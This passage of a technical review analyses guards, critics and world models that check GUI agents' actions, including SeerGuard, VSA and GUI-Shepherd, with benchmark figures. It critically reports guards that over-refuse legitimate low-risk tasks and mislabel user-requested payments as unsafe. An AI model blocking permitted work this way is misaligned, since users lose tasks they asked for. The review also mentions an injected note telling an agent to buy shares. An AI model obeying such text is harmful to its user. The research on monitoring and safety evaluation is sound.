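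The summary also takes less time than the critique, adding 3.3 seconds per step compared with 5.9. Together they more than double the policy's time per step, adding over two minutes to a 15-step task. The full system is still faster than the score-based judges, which take 31.8 and 41.7 seconds per step because they always need a second proposal and evaluate each proposal separately.

Lee and colleagues also tested the two measures meant to prevent blind trust in the description. Without the red X, success with Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 25.3% to 20.8% on the web and from 51.5% to 46.4% on phones. The web figure is lower than the 23.4% achieved with the summary and no critique, so a critic that isn't shown where a click lands may be worse than none, though the difference is only four tasks.

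Hiding the description during training made no difference on the web. On phones, success was 47.1% when the description was always visible, 51.5% when Lee and colleagues hid it in 30% of the examples, and 49.3% when they hid it in half. They suggest that hiding it too often leaves the critic poorly prepared for live use, where the description is always present. The gain from 47.1% to 51.5% is a difference of six tasks, so the best proportion is uncertain.

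HIVIG's critic still makes visual mistakes. It approved a click on dark red in Windows Paint when the task called for red. When another agent was supposed to delete an alarm but only collapsed its details, the critic recorded a successful deletion in the summary. Such an error can persist into later steps because each new summary builds on the previous one, and a summary that lists the alarm as deleted gives the policy no reason to try again.

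## Predicting the next screen before judging

GUI-Critic-R1 and HIVIG both write a short prediction of an action's effect before giving a verdict. A world model specialises in this step, predicting the next screen from the current one and a proposed action. A judge then evaluates the predicted screen. If the prediction is right, the judge has much the same evidence as one that reviews an action after it runs, but the device has not yet changed.

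*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of predicting the next screen to two web agents. WMA described the next page in words. WebDreamer simulated the outcomes of several actions in words, then had a language model score them.

### Words, layouts and images

Suppose an agent proposes pressing Delete in the recording app. A forecast in words might read "a dialog asks whether to delete the recording". A layout forecast lists each element's type and position, in this case a box in the middle of the screen with two buttons. An image forecast is a complete picture of the new screen.

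Images contain the most detail and take the most computation. Yu and colleagues argue that a safety judge can do without them, and they split the prediction into two parts:

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ p(o′ | z, o) × p(z | o, a)

Here o is the current screen, a is the action, o′ is the next screen, and z is a change in the app's state, such as "the recording is gone". The sum is over all possible changes. The factor p(z | o, a) is the probability of a change given the current screen and the action, and p(o′ | z, o) is the probability of the next screen given that change and the current screen. An action is usually dangerous because of the change it causes, so their system describes that change in a sentence or two and doesn't generate the next screen.

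Layouts also take little compute to predict, but a list of element types and positions contains no text. A dialog that confirms a deletion and one that asks for a new name could produce almost the same list.

### SeerGuard

SeerGuard, from July 2026, is a guard for phone agents. It first reads the user's instruction and refuses the task if it is openly harmful. If the task goes ahead, the same model checks every action before it runs. It takes the task, the screenshot and the proposed action, and writes a prediction of the next state, a reason, and a label of "safe" or "unsafe".

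An "unsafe" label ends the whole task. *SafePred* (2026), an earlier guard for computer-use agents, instead uses its predictions to help the agent replan. On the short-term risks in OS-Harm, a set of risky desktop tasks, it raised the success rate from 21.4% to 42.9%.

Yu and colleagues built SeerGuard's model by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 148,000 examples. About 59,000 are general safety questions in text, 48,000 are yes-or-no questions about the next screen, and 33,000 are phone screens with actions, predicted results and safety labels. The other 8,000 describe risky and harmless phone actions in text only.

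Some of these labels don't reflect what the user asked for. In one example, the user wants to buy a white T-shirt, but pressing the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" on the grounds that it leads to an unauthorised payment. In another, the user asks to link a credit card, and typing the card number is labelled "unsafe". A model trained on such examples will tend to refuse sensitive actions even when the task requires them.

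The main test used MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. In 136 of the high-risk tasks, the instruction looks harmless and the danger appears only on the way. For example, a user asks the agent to check the latest post in a notes app, and the post tells the agent to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. The safety-utility score combines two rates:

score = ω × (share of high-risk tasks refused) + (1 − ω) × (share of low-risk tasks completed)

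SeerGuard raised the score of a Qwen3-VL-8B agent from 0.191 to 0.596 with ω = 0.8, which gives refusals four times the weight of completions. Prompting the agent to reason about safety raised the score to only 0.219, screening the instruction alone raised it to 0.248, and checking the actions alone raised it to 0.503.

Much of the increase did not depend on the special training. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in the same guard role reached 0.554.

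The score also gives a lot of credit for refusals. An agent that refused every task would get 0.8, more than any agent in the experiment. Yu and colleagues therefore report a second score, which penalises completed high-risk tasks and refused low-risk ones. Lower is better on this second score. At the same weighting, refusing every task gets 0.2, and the Qwen3-VL-8B agent with SeerGuard gets 0.135.

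The refusal and completion rates are more informative than the scores, and scores at two different weights are enough to calculate them. At ω = 0.5, the unguarded Qwen3-VL-8B agent scores 0.277, so its two rates add up to 0.554. Combining that sum with its score of 0.191 at the other weight gives a refusal rate of about 13% and a completion rate of about 42%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

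| Agent | Guard | High-risk refused | High-risk completed | Low-risk completed | Low-risk refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 13% | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Untrained model | 62% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SeerGuard | 66% | 13% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 49% | 37% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | SeerGuard | 69% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 49% | 46% | 93% | 0% |
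| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SeerGuard | 79% | 16% | 69% | 26% |

SeerGuard sharply reduced the number of high-risk tasks that the agents completed. However, the two stronger agents each lost about a quarter of the low-risk tasks, so it is hard to accept Yu and colleagues' description of the loss of usability as minimal. Training the guard reduced its refusals of low-risk tasks from 29% to 17%.

SeerGuard's model made similar errors in a second test, on recorded episodes from the MobileRisk collection. It flagged 79% of the 102 unsafe episodes but also about 40% of the 102 safe ones. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.1% for the untrained model, which caught fewer unsafe episodes and raised fewer false alarms.

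The forecasts are moderately accurate. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70.2% before training and 83.2% for people. Yu and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict phone screens but not to judge safety. It predicted slightly better than the untrained model but was worse at recognising unsafe episodes, so better forecasting alone did not improve safety judgements.

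The SeerGuard paper did not test a version that rates the risk without first writing a forecast. Its results show that this kind of guard can stop many harmful actions, but not how much the prediction contributes. The check is fairly quick, at about 1.7 seconds per action.

### Choosing among predicted screens

A forecast can also help an agent choose between several actions. PrecogUI, which Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *PrecogUI*, presented in September 2026, does this with layouts. It is meant for phones on which pop-ups, blank screens and delays interrupt the task. A language model proposes candidate actions, and a small image-generation-style model predicts the layout that would follow each one. PrecogUI then computes

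reliability = (1 − similarity) × w, where similarity = 2m / (n + n′)

Here n and n′ are the numbers of elements in the current and predicted layouts, and m is the number that match in position. The weight w is 0 if fixed rules detect a serious problem in the predicted layout, such as a pop-up that covers several buttons, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a screen has 10 elements. If one action is predicted to lead to a screen with 12 elements, 4 of which match the current screen, the similarity is 8/22 and the reliability is about 0.64. If another action is predicted to leave 9 of the 10 elements in place, the similarity is 0.9 and the reliability is 0.1. PrecogUI executes the first action because its reliability is higher.

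This formula mostly measures how much the screen will change. That is a reasonable signal for navigation, where a failed tap usually changes nothing, but it has little to do with whether the change is correct. Ticking the right box can alter almost nothing, while tapping an advertisement by mistake replaces the whole page.

Kang and colleagues measured both problems. Correct actions with little layout change made up 8.6% of their test steps, and the formula alone misjudged 72.4% of them. Wrong actions with a large change made up 5.2%, and it misjudged 68.1% of those. Together, these errors affected almost one test step in ten. The complete system reduces the two error rates to 18.3% and 12.7%, but partly by checking the real screen after the action.

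Forecasting still seems to help when the screen is full of interruptions. On Kang and colleagues' own benchmark of disturbed tasks, adding forecasting to an agent with a memory of past cases raised success from 52.1% to 61.8%. The gain on undisturbed tasks was only 2.3 points.

VisCritic, from June 2026, compares real screenshots after an action runs, but it also has an optional mode for choosing an action in advance. Another model predicts the screen that would follow each candidate action, a program renders the prediction as a simplified image, and VisCritic picks the candidate whose image looks most like a success.

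*VisCritic* favors checking real screenshots over predicted ones, citing a test in which removing the check after the action lowered success on AndroidWorld from 24.8% to 21.4%. The test used only 34 tasks, so the difference is about one task. Checking the real screenshot still makes sense for actions the agent can reverse, especially since the check takes only 66 milliseconds.

### How a wrong forecast becomes a wrong verdict

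Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a recording from a playlist. The screen lists recordings, each with a bin icon beside it. Clicking the icon removes the recording from the playlist if the agent opened the list from the Playlists tab, but deletes the file if it opened the list from the Files tab. The two lists look identical, and the agent opened this one from Files.

1. The policy proposes tapping the bin icon.
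2. The world model receives the screenshot and the action. In most similar apps the icon is harmless, so it predicts that the recording will leave the playlist.
3. The judge compares this with the request, finds that it matches, and approves the tap.
4. The app deletes the file.

The judge reasoned correctly from a false premise. The mistake isn't visible on the new screen either, because the recording has disappeared from the list, as the world model predicted. A judge that compares the prediction with the real screenshot would record a success.

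The opposite error is also possible. If the agent had come from Playlists and the world model predicted a deletion, the judge would block a harmless tap, which would end the task in SeerGuard.

In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases from real Android apps. It has 800 pairs in which the screen and the action are the same but the outcome differs, for example because the agent copied different text before pressing Paste. None of the three existing world models they tested predicted both outcomes correctly for any pair. This was inevitable, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input can't be right about two different outcomes, whatever its size or training data.

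The agent's history often contains the missing fact, as it does in the playlist example. When Liu and colleagues gave the world models the full history, the models got both halves right in 5% to 16% of pairs. A separate model trained to work out the hidden facts from the history raised this to 60% to 77%. SeerGuard's check of each action uses only the current screenshot, so it could not tell the two lists apart.

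Even a usually accurate forecast can mislead a judge if it gives only the most likely outcome. Suppose the bin icon deletes the file in 10% of similar cases, and that losing a file is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless tap. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for tapping and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for refusing, so the agent should stop or ask the user. But a judge that receives only "the recording will leave the playlist" has no information about this risk. SeerGuard and PrecogUI both produce a single forecast for each action, without the probability of other outcomes.

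### What a perfect forecast would add

If wrong forecasts were the main obstacle, judges with perfect forecasts should do much better. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (November 2026), using agents that had a tutorial for each task. The tests covered 360 everyday desktop tasks from OSWorld and 169 tasks in scientific software. People checked 110 of the tutorials, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web.

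At each step the policy proposed three actions, and a judge running on the same model picked one. In some runs the judge also received written forecasts. In others it received real screenshots of the result of each action. Nguyen and colleagues obtained these by saving the state of the virtual computer, executing each candidate action, and restoring the saved state. The screenshots were close to the best prediction of the next screen that any world model could make.

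The table gives average success rates over three runs, with up to 50 steps for the everyday tasks. The policy had the tutorial whenever the judge did.

| What the judge received | Everyday, Qwen3-VL-32B | Everyday, Qwen3.8-27B | Scientific, Qwen3-VL-32B | Scientific, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial or forecast | 47.4% | 65.1% | 18.3% | 30.4% |
| Tutorial | 57.4% | 71.0% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
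| Tutorial and forecast in words, one step ahead | 54.0% | 71.7% | 35.3% | 42.6% |
| Tutorial and real screenshot, one step ahead | 57.5% | 70.7% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| Tutorial and real screenshots, three steps ahead | 58.0% | 72.3% | 42.4% | 49.9% |

The tutorials made a large difference, but the real screenshots added at most about two points, which was not statistically significant. Text forecasts lowered success on the scientific tasks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problems with text forecasts to invented details.

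One explanation is that a tutorial already describes what each action does, so a forecast is partly redundant. Without tutorials, showing Qwen3-VL-32B real screenshots from two steps ahead did raise its success rate on everyday tasks, but only from 47.4% to 50.6%, even though real screenshots are equivalent to a perfect forecast.

The larger problem seems to be that the judges made poor use of the screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify 2,116 failures in which the judge had real future screens. The most common cause was that the judge wrongly believed the task was already complete. The second was that it failed to recognise which future brought the task closer to completion. The judge also often chose to repeat an action that had already failed.

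These judges had no special training and all came from one family of models, so a judge trained to compare predicted outcomes might do better. Because the experiment measured task completion, it provides little evidence about guards such as SeerGuard, which are meant to stop harmful actions that ordinary desktop tasks rarely involve.

Training the judge may be more worthwhile than training a world model, at least for choosing actions. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on recorded correct actions to rank candidates directly, much as V-Droid's verifier does. The judge raised success rates on AndroidWorld by 5.8 to 16.4 points with three different policies and beat the methods that used forecasts. In unfamiliar apps, every method that used forecasts did worse than taking the action the policy was most confident in. Tang and colleagues propose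 measuring a world model by its "decision value", meaning how much its forecasts improve on a strong judge that works without them.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for safety, although it tested guards on digital workflows and simulated household tasks rather than on screens. On the workflows, blocking actions predicted to be risky and asking the agent to revise them raised a Qwen3.5-27B agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. The score was 84.7 when each action was run in a sandbox first to give the guard the action's real immediate effect. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text gave a safety score of about 88.6, though the task completion score fell by 10.5 points.

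That pattern suggests that much of the safety gain came from interrupting the agent and making it try something else. But across the study's four agents, this kind of guarding used an average of 6.3 times as many tokens per workflow as running without it.

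## Checking actions against rules derived from the request

SeerGuard, like the learned critics before it, relies on a model's verdict at every step. VeriSafe Agent (VSA), which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) presented at MobiCom, uses a language model mainly at the start of a task. The model translates the user's request into logical conditions, and a program checks the agent's actions against these conditions before the actions run. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who built HIVIG.)

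The main attraction of fixed rules is consistency. In the VSA tests, a model acting as judge sometimes rejected an action, then accepted it when the agent proposed it again. A program that applies fixed conditions to the same facts gives the same result each time.

### Turning a request into rules

Rules in VSA all have the same form, which resembles that of logic programming languages such as Datalog:

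condition 1 ∧ condition 2 ∧ … ∧ condition n ⇒ objective

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the agent may carry out the objective only when every condition holds. Each condition describes one part of the app's state and can contain several comparisons.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room on 14 March for two guests, for no more than €150. The rules could be:

Stay(date = 14 March, guests = 2) ∧ Room(price ≤ 150, available = True) ⇒ Book

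Book ∧ Result(success = True) ⇒ Done

The first rule's objective, Book, is a condition in the second, so the task counts as done only after a permitted booking has gone through. Additional rules can cover other acceptable endings. In a restaurant example from *VeriSafe Agent*, the task is also complete if the restaurant has no table before 19:00.

GPT-4o writes the rules from the request and a list of states the app can report. A program checks the draft for syntax and type errors, such as a rule that a restaurant name be "at least 100", and returns any errors to the model for correction. A model then translates the rules back into ordinary language, and another model compares the result with the original request. VSA can also store successful translations and reuse parts of them for later requests in the same app.

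### What the app's developer supplies

To check a tap in advance, VSA needs information about what the tap would change. The app's developer defines the relevant states and their variables, such as a Stay with a date and a number of guests, and attaches a short piece of code, called a trigger, to each important button. When the agent presses the button, the trigger intercepts the press and reports the values that would result. The button's original code runs only if VSA approves.

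In the published restaurant-search example, the definition and trigger for one state together take about ten lines of code. An app with many states would need more.

A trigger does the job of a world model, but it has access to facts that the screen doesn't show. In the earlier playlist example, the app has the information that determines whether the bin icon deletes the file. A trigger could pass that information to VSA, which would then not have to guess from the screen.

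Some results, such as whether the hotel accepts the booking, depend on a remote server. The developer's code can report these only after the action, and VSA checks them then.

Developers also decide how finely to divide the app's state. Checking every field of an address as the agent types it would produce false alarms, because an unfinished address looks wrong, but checking too little lets errors through. The VSA paper recommends starting with detailed checks and relaxing them where they cause false alarms, since a missed error can be more serious than a false alarm.

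### Warnings and blocks

VSA treats ordinary steps more leniently than steps that achieve an objective. Here is how it would handle four actions in the hotel example:

| Proposed action | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Select 14 March | The date matches | The action runs |
| Select 15 March | The date does not match | VSA warns the agent, but allows the action if the agent repeats it |
| Press Book for a €140 room, with the right date and guests | Every condition holds | The action runs |
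| Press Book for a €165 room | The price is above 150 | VSA blocks the action, however often the agent repeats it |

Ordinary steps get only a warning because a correct sequence of actions can produce wrong values along the way. For example, an agent buying three apples may press a plus button three times, and the quantity is wrong until the last press.

The feedback names the condition that failed. In VSA's flight example, an agent that picks the wrong return date receives the message "Return date should be Nov. 9th, but found Nov. 11th". VSA also gives the agent a plain-language version of the rules, marking the conditions it has already met. The agent receives this "roadmap" whether or not it has made a mistake.

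One weakness of the strict check is that the agent decides when it applies. The VSA researchers changed the agent's prompt so that the agent flags any action meant to achieve one of the objectives. If the agent presses Book expecting the button to open more details about the room, it has no reason to add the flag, and the €165 booking would get only a warning. Attaching the strict check to the button itself would avoid this problem.

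### Accuracy on 300 instructions

The VSA researchers tested the system on 300 instructions in 18 apps. Half came with a recording of actions that carried them out correctly. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail in the instruction so that it no longer matched the recording, for example by replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books". Of the 150 recordings, 125 covered mostly simple tasks and averaged 5.67 steps, while 25 covered complex tasks and averaged 19.16.

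They compared VSA with reflection, in which GPT-4o judges each action either before or after it runs. The positive class is an error. A false positive is therefore a correct execution that the method rejects, and a false negative is a mismatch that it misses. The accuracy, precision and recall in *VeriSafe Agent* imply these overall rates:

| Method | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
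|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection before the action | 78.3% | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Reflection after the action | 91.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| VSA without stored translations | 94.3% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| VSA with stored translations | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

VSA's advantage was largest on the complex tasks, where reflection before the action rejected 60% of the correct executions, while VSA rejected 20% without stored translations and 8% with them. On simple tasks, reflection after the action was 94.8% accurate, nearly matching the 95.6% accuracy of VSA without stored translations.

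VSA's lead over reflection is larger in the conference slides for *VeriSafe Agent* than in the preprint, because the slides give the same scores for VSA but lower ones for reflection. On simple tasks, for example, reflection after the action has an F1 score of 84.7% in the slides and 94.8% in the preprint.

The 98.3% figure also assumes that VSA already has a list of suitable conditions for each instruction. The researchers did not study how to build such a list, so 94.3% is a better guide to how VSA would handle an unfamiliar request.

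Even that figure comes from favourable conditions. The researchers did not have the source code of the commercial apps, so they annotated the screens by hand to imitate what developers would supply. The errors in the test were changed details in the instructions, which rules can express easily, rather than mistakes that agents had made themselves, such as clicks that miss their target.

Most of VSA's mistakes seem to be random translation errors. When the researchers repeated the whole process up to nine times on the complex tasks and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 88% to 96% without stored translations and from 94% to 100% with them. Voting did not improve reflection, which suggests that GPT-4o kept making the same errors of judgment.

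VSA also costs less than reflection on long tasks. Reflection calls a model at every step, which roughly doubles the agent's cost, whereas most of VSA's cost comes from translating the request once.

### Whether the agent completes more tasks

In a live test, M3A running on GPT-4o completed 10 of the 25 complex tasks without help. Neither kind of reflection helped it complete any of the other 15, but VSA helped it complete 9 of them without stored translations and 13 with them. The paper's claim that VSA raises task completion by 90% to 130% refers to these increases, from 10 tasks to 19 and 23.

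These are large gains, but the checking may not be responsible for all of them. When asked to upvote a Reddit comment, M3A on its own kept switching the upvote on and off because it did not track that it had already voted. The roadmap solved this by listing the vote as done. HIVIG's running summary helped its agents in a similar way. The VSA researchers did not test the roadmap without the checks, so the contribution of each is unknown.

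### When the translation is wrong

A wrong rule stays in force for the whole task, whereas a critic that misjudges one step may still judge the next one correctly. If the model writes "guests = 3" for the hotel request, VSA will block every correct booking, however many times the agent retries. The VSA paper acknowledges this risk, although it did not end a task in the paper's tests, and accepts occasional false alarms in exchange for strict checks.

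A missing condition can do more harm. If the model leaves out the price limit, VSA will approve a room at any price, and nothing will appear to be wrong. Translating the rules back into ordinary language should expose an omission like this, but it is less likely to expose an ambiguity. The €150 could be a limit per night or for the whole stay, and if the models make the same assumption when translating in both directions, the two versions will match.

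*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested how well language models translate technical requirements into a logic that can express the order of events. The models were accurate enough to be useful without special training. Their success depended less on how complicated a requirement looked than on how directly its phrases corresponded to logical operations. A long list of explicit conditions may therefore be easier to translate than a short, vague request.

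VSA's checks also depend on a model to compare text, because apps and users can write the same thing differently, such as "Jan 01" and "January 1st". This embedding model turns each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and VSA treats two texts as equal if their similarity reaches 0.7. VSA could therefore accept the wrong hotel if its name is similar enough to the right one.

### Apps without developer support

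VSA can't check an app this way unless someone supplies the states and triggers. The researchers suggest using the state management built into common app frameworks. They also consider having a language model define the states, but warn that its mistakes would make the checks less reliable.

Other systems need less from the app. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) describes a guard called COMMITJIT, which checks that the amounts, dates and identifiers an agent is about to enter or submit come from text the user has authorised. The guard takes less than 5 milliseconds, and the paper reports no false vetoes. It should catch an invented price, but tracing a value to its source is not enough to catch one entered in the wrong field, such as a check-out date entered as the check-in date.

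*interwhen* (2026) keeps the explicit conditions but has a model apply them. Its monitor for a travel-booking agent takes constraints from the user's instructions. Before each call that creates, changes or cancels a booking, the model decides whether the call violates a constraint, is consistent with it, or can't yet be judged. This handles loose wording and needs no triggers, but every check again risks a mistaken verdict. The monitor also judges software calls, whose contents are explicit, rather than taps on a screen.

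Coati (Ying and colleagues, November 2026) keeps its own evidence without the app's help. Its host, the program that runs on the phone, records the changes around each tap, the last result screen from each app, and a log of repeated actions. When the agent reports that it has finished, a model compares this evidence with the request, without first translating the request into rules.

The log helped on a task to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. In an early run, the agent hid one of six such listings and declared the task complete. The model approved this because the other five were further down the list and not visible on the final screen. Once the host recorded which items the agent had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list, all five test runs succeeded.

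Coati's evidence is limited to what its host can observe from outside the app. In one AndroidWorld task, a tap made the brightness slider look full although the setting was slightly below the maximum. A trigger inside the settings app could have reported the real value. Most of Coati's evidence also arrives after the action. Coati does use a model to check the action before the agent presses a button such as submit, but if that check fails to run, the action goes ahead.

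### Conditions the user never stated

Even a perfect translation of the request into rules covers only what the user asked for. *AmbiBench* (2026), a collection of phone tasks with incomplete requests, gives the example of a customer who orders a meal with a Coke and wants no ice in the drink, but doesn't say so. The order then uses the app's default ice setting, which breaks no rule derived from the request.

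The same gap can let a destructive action through. If a user asks an agent to rename a recording, the rules describe the new name. Pressing Delete changes a state that those rules don't cover, so VSA, as described, would have no condition to check and would let the action run.

Some constraints are apparent only from the user's files or apps. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) built 45 desktop tasks by adding such constraints to the environment and leaving the original requests unchanged. The best guard tested judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly on a separate set of examples, but accuracy dropped substantially on actions from the modified tasks. Rules derived from the request alone would have a further disadvantage, since the request doesn't contain the constraint.

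One response is to add a model that judges actions in context. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) combines a rule-based checker with a model that examines the screen and the action. In its strict mode, it flags the agent's behaviour as unsafe if either one raises an alarm. This can catch errors the rules don't cover, but it also adds the model's false alarms to those of the rules.

Another option is to get the missing conditions from the user. But *AM-Bench* (2026) found that when constraints were unclear, agents complied less well and seldom asked for clarification. It recommends that users specify in advance what an agent may access, what it may do and which changes need approval.

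Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, give users a place to write such conditions. Their system, TaskVM, lists the values the agent should establish beside the facts it must preserve. If a user postpones a briefing, for example, the calendar entry should change but a flight booking should not. The task is valid only if the observed state satisfies both lists:

valid ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

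Here ⊨ means "satisfies". In a test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met such conditions more often than ordinary agents but used more computation. The user still has to think of what needs protecting, and TaskVM checks the screen only after the agent has acted. Protecting the audio recording would require checking the preserved list before the agent presses Delete, for example with a VSA trigger on that button.

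## Using one judge to choose actions and to reward them in training

Blocking Delete protects one recording, but the policy is still just as likely to propose Delete on the next task. Training can change the policy, and a judge that already scores proposed actions can supply the reward.

Chen and colleagues built GUI-Shepherd for both purposes. It takes only the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and writes a short reason followed by True or False. Because it doesn't need the next screen, an agent can use it to pick an action on a live phone, and a training program can use the same verdicts as process rewards. The judge starts from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which also serves as the policy.

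### Choosing one of three proposals

On AndroidWorld, the policy proposes three actions at each step, and the agent executes the one with the highest score:

a* = arg max L(I, s, a)

Here, I is the instruction, s is the screenshot, and a is a proposed action. L is the judge's logit for the word True, the raw score a language model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. V-Droid ranks every action its rules can list, whereas GUI-Shepherd can choose only from actions the policy proposes.

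This score ignores the logit for False, so it can rank actions differently than the probability of True would. Suppose one action gets logits of 12 for True and 11 for False, and another gets 11 and 6. The agent picks the first, but if True and False are the only two options, the probability of True is 73% for the first and 99% for the second. Chen and colleagues did not test whether ranking by probability would work better.

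### Rewarding each step

In training, the reward for step t combines the judge's verdict with a check that the policy has written its action in a valid format:

rₜ = w₁ × judge(I, sₜ, aₜ) + w₂ × format(aₜ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. PPO then needs the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Chen and colleagues calculate this with a standard method called generalised advantage estimation:

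δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

V(s) is a second network's estimate of the total reward still to come from screen s. The term δₜ is the difference between what happened at step t and that estimate. The advantage Aₜ is the sum of these differences from step t to the end of the episode, with each one's weight equal to γλ times the weight of the one before. The number γ discounts future rewards, and λ controls how far later events affect the credit for an earlier action.

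Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a recording. The agent opens the recording's menu, presses Delete and declares the task finished. The judge scores these actions 1, 0 and 0. Chen and colleagues do not state their weights or discount factors, so this example uses γ = 1, λ = 0.5 and made-up value estimates, and leaves out the format term.

| Action | Reward | Value before | Value after | δ | Advantage |
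|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Press Delete | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.90 |
| Declare the task finished | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

The first advantage is 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.15. So training makes pressing Delete much less likely and opening the menu slightly more likely, even though the task failed.

A process reward does not guarantee this result. With λ = 1, the later mistakes would count in full, and opening the menu would get 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.4. With an outcome reward, all three steps would get a reward of 0, and opening the menu could earn credit only if the second network had already learned that doing so improves the chance of success. GUI-Shepherd also helps with this dependence on what the second network has learned, because Chen and colleagues start that network from the judge's weights.

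### Results in each role

Both uses of the judge raised success on AndroidWorld.

| Setup | Success | Tasks completed out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 32.8% | 38 |
| GUI-Shepherd chooses among three proposals | 37.9% | 44 |
| PPO with an outcome reward only | 37.0% | 43 |
| PPO with GUI-Shepherd's rewards | 40.5% | 47 |

A version of GRPO with an outcome reward also reached 37.0%. Process rewards therefore beat outcome rewards by four tasks, which is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. The selector also completed two fewer tasks than it did here in Chen and colleagues' comparison of label sources.

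The policy also trained on AndroidWorld, so its gains, like the judge's, may be smaller in unfamiliar apps. Chen and colleagues did not report a system in which a policy trained on GUI-Shepherd's rewards also uses the judge to choose actions.

Using the judge to choose actions adds two extra proposals and three judgements to every step for as long as the agent is in use, whereas using it to reward actions adds computation only during training.

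AndroidControl covers more apps but tests single recorded steps. The table separates choosing the right kind of action, such as a click, from getting the whole action right, including its position or text. For this test, GUI-Shepherd chose among five proposed actions when used as a selector and supplied the rewards for GRPO when used in training.

| Setup | Kind, goal only | Whole action, goal only | Kind, with step instructions | Whole action, with step instructions |
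|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 77.4% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Trained with GUI-Shepherd's rewards | 79.6% | 64.5% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| GUI-Shepherd as selector | 81.7% | 65.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% |

The selector helped when the policy had to work out the next step from the overall goal, but it made almost no difference when an instruction already described the step. Its benefit here therefore comes mainly from choosing better next steps.

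To estimate what a perfect judge could achieve, Chen and colleagues also trained the policy with rewards based on the recorded correct actions. On AndroidControl's validation data, this raised the share of steps with the right kind of action from 77.5% to 79.6%. GUI-Shepherd's rewards raised it to 79.3% after longer training, so a more accurate judge would have added little in this setting.

### Does the judge need to reason, or to be a separate model?

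Having the judge write a reason before its verdict made little difference. With three proposals per step, a judge trained to give only the verdict led the policy to the right kind of action on 80.9% of steps and to the right whole action on 64.9%. A judge that wrote its reasoning first reached 81.1% and 65.2%. These gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points are a small benefit for the extra work of generating an explanation of every proposal, though Chen and colleagues call the improvement notable. The result is consistent with the argument in *GAIA* that a trained judge can do without a critique, at least when the agent uses only the score.

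The policy alone chose the right kind of action on 77.4% of steps and got the whole action right on 62.3%. When it ranked its own three proposals by its internal scores, those figures rose to 80.8% and 64.8%, most of the improvement achieved with GUI-Shepherd's trained judge. Chen and colleagues call the judge's advantage over self-ranking substantial, but these numbers do not support that. The judge may help more over whole tasks, but they did not report that comparison.

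Raising the number of proposals from three to five increased the share of correct actions by 0.6 percentage points on both measures, and going from five to sixteen added almost nothing.

If a policy can already rank its own proposals fairly well, developers can try to train it to both propose and rank actions better. In one form of joint training, the model writes an action and then a score for that action, and gets a separate reward for each. If it wrongly proposes Delete but gives it a low score, training makes Delete less likely and the low score more likely. A single reward for the whole answer would either encourage the bad action or discourage the accurate score.

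Trained this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 70.9% of AndroidControl steps right with one proposal and 72.7% when it used its own scores to choose the best of eight. With ordinary GRPO training, the same model got about 71% right whether it made one proposal or eight. Learning to score added about 10% to the training time.

Rewarding the model for correct yes-or-no verdicts produced scores that gave no improvement when used to choose among eight proposals. As the policy improved, nearly all the examples that earned this reward were correct actions, so the model got little practice in telling good proposals from slightly better ones. A reward based on comparisons between answers produced more varied scores and made the ranking useful.

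Joint training avoids the need for a separate judge, but the improvement was less than two points. The model also brings the same weaknesses to both jobs. If it mistakes a bin icon for an archive icon when it proposes an action, it will probably make the same mistake when it scores that action.

### Filtering examples before training

A judge can also improve training by removing bad examples, without supplying a reward. In *OS-Oracle*, two agents attempted phone tasks written by GPT-4o, producing 10,000 steps. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate either all the steps or only those that OS-Oracle-7B had approved. The model completed 10.3% of AndroidWorld tasks before this training, 12.1% after training on all the steps and 15.5% after training on only the approved ones.

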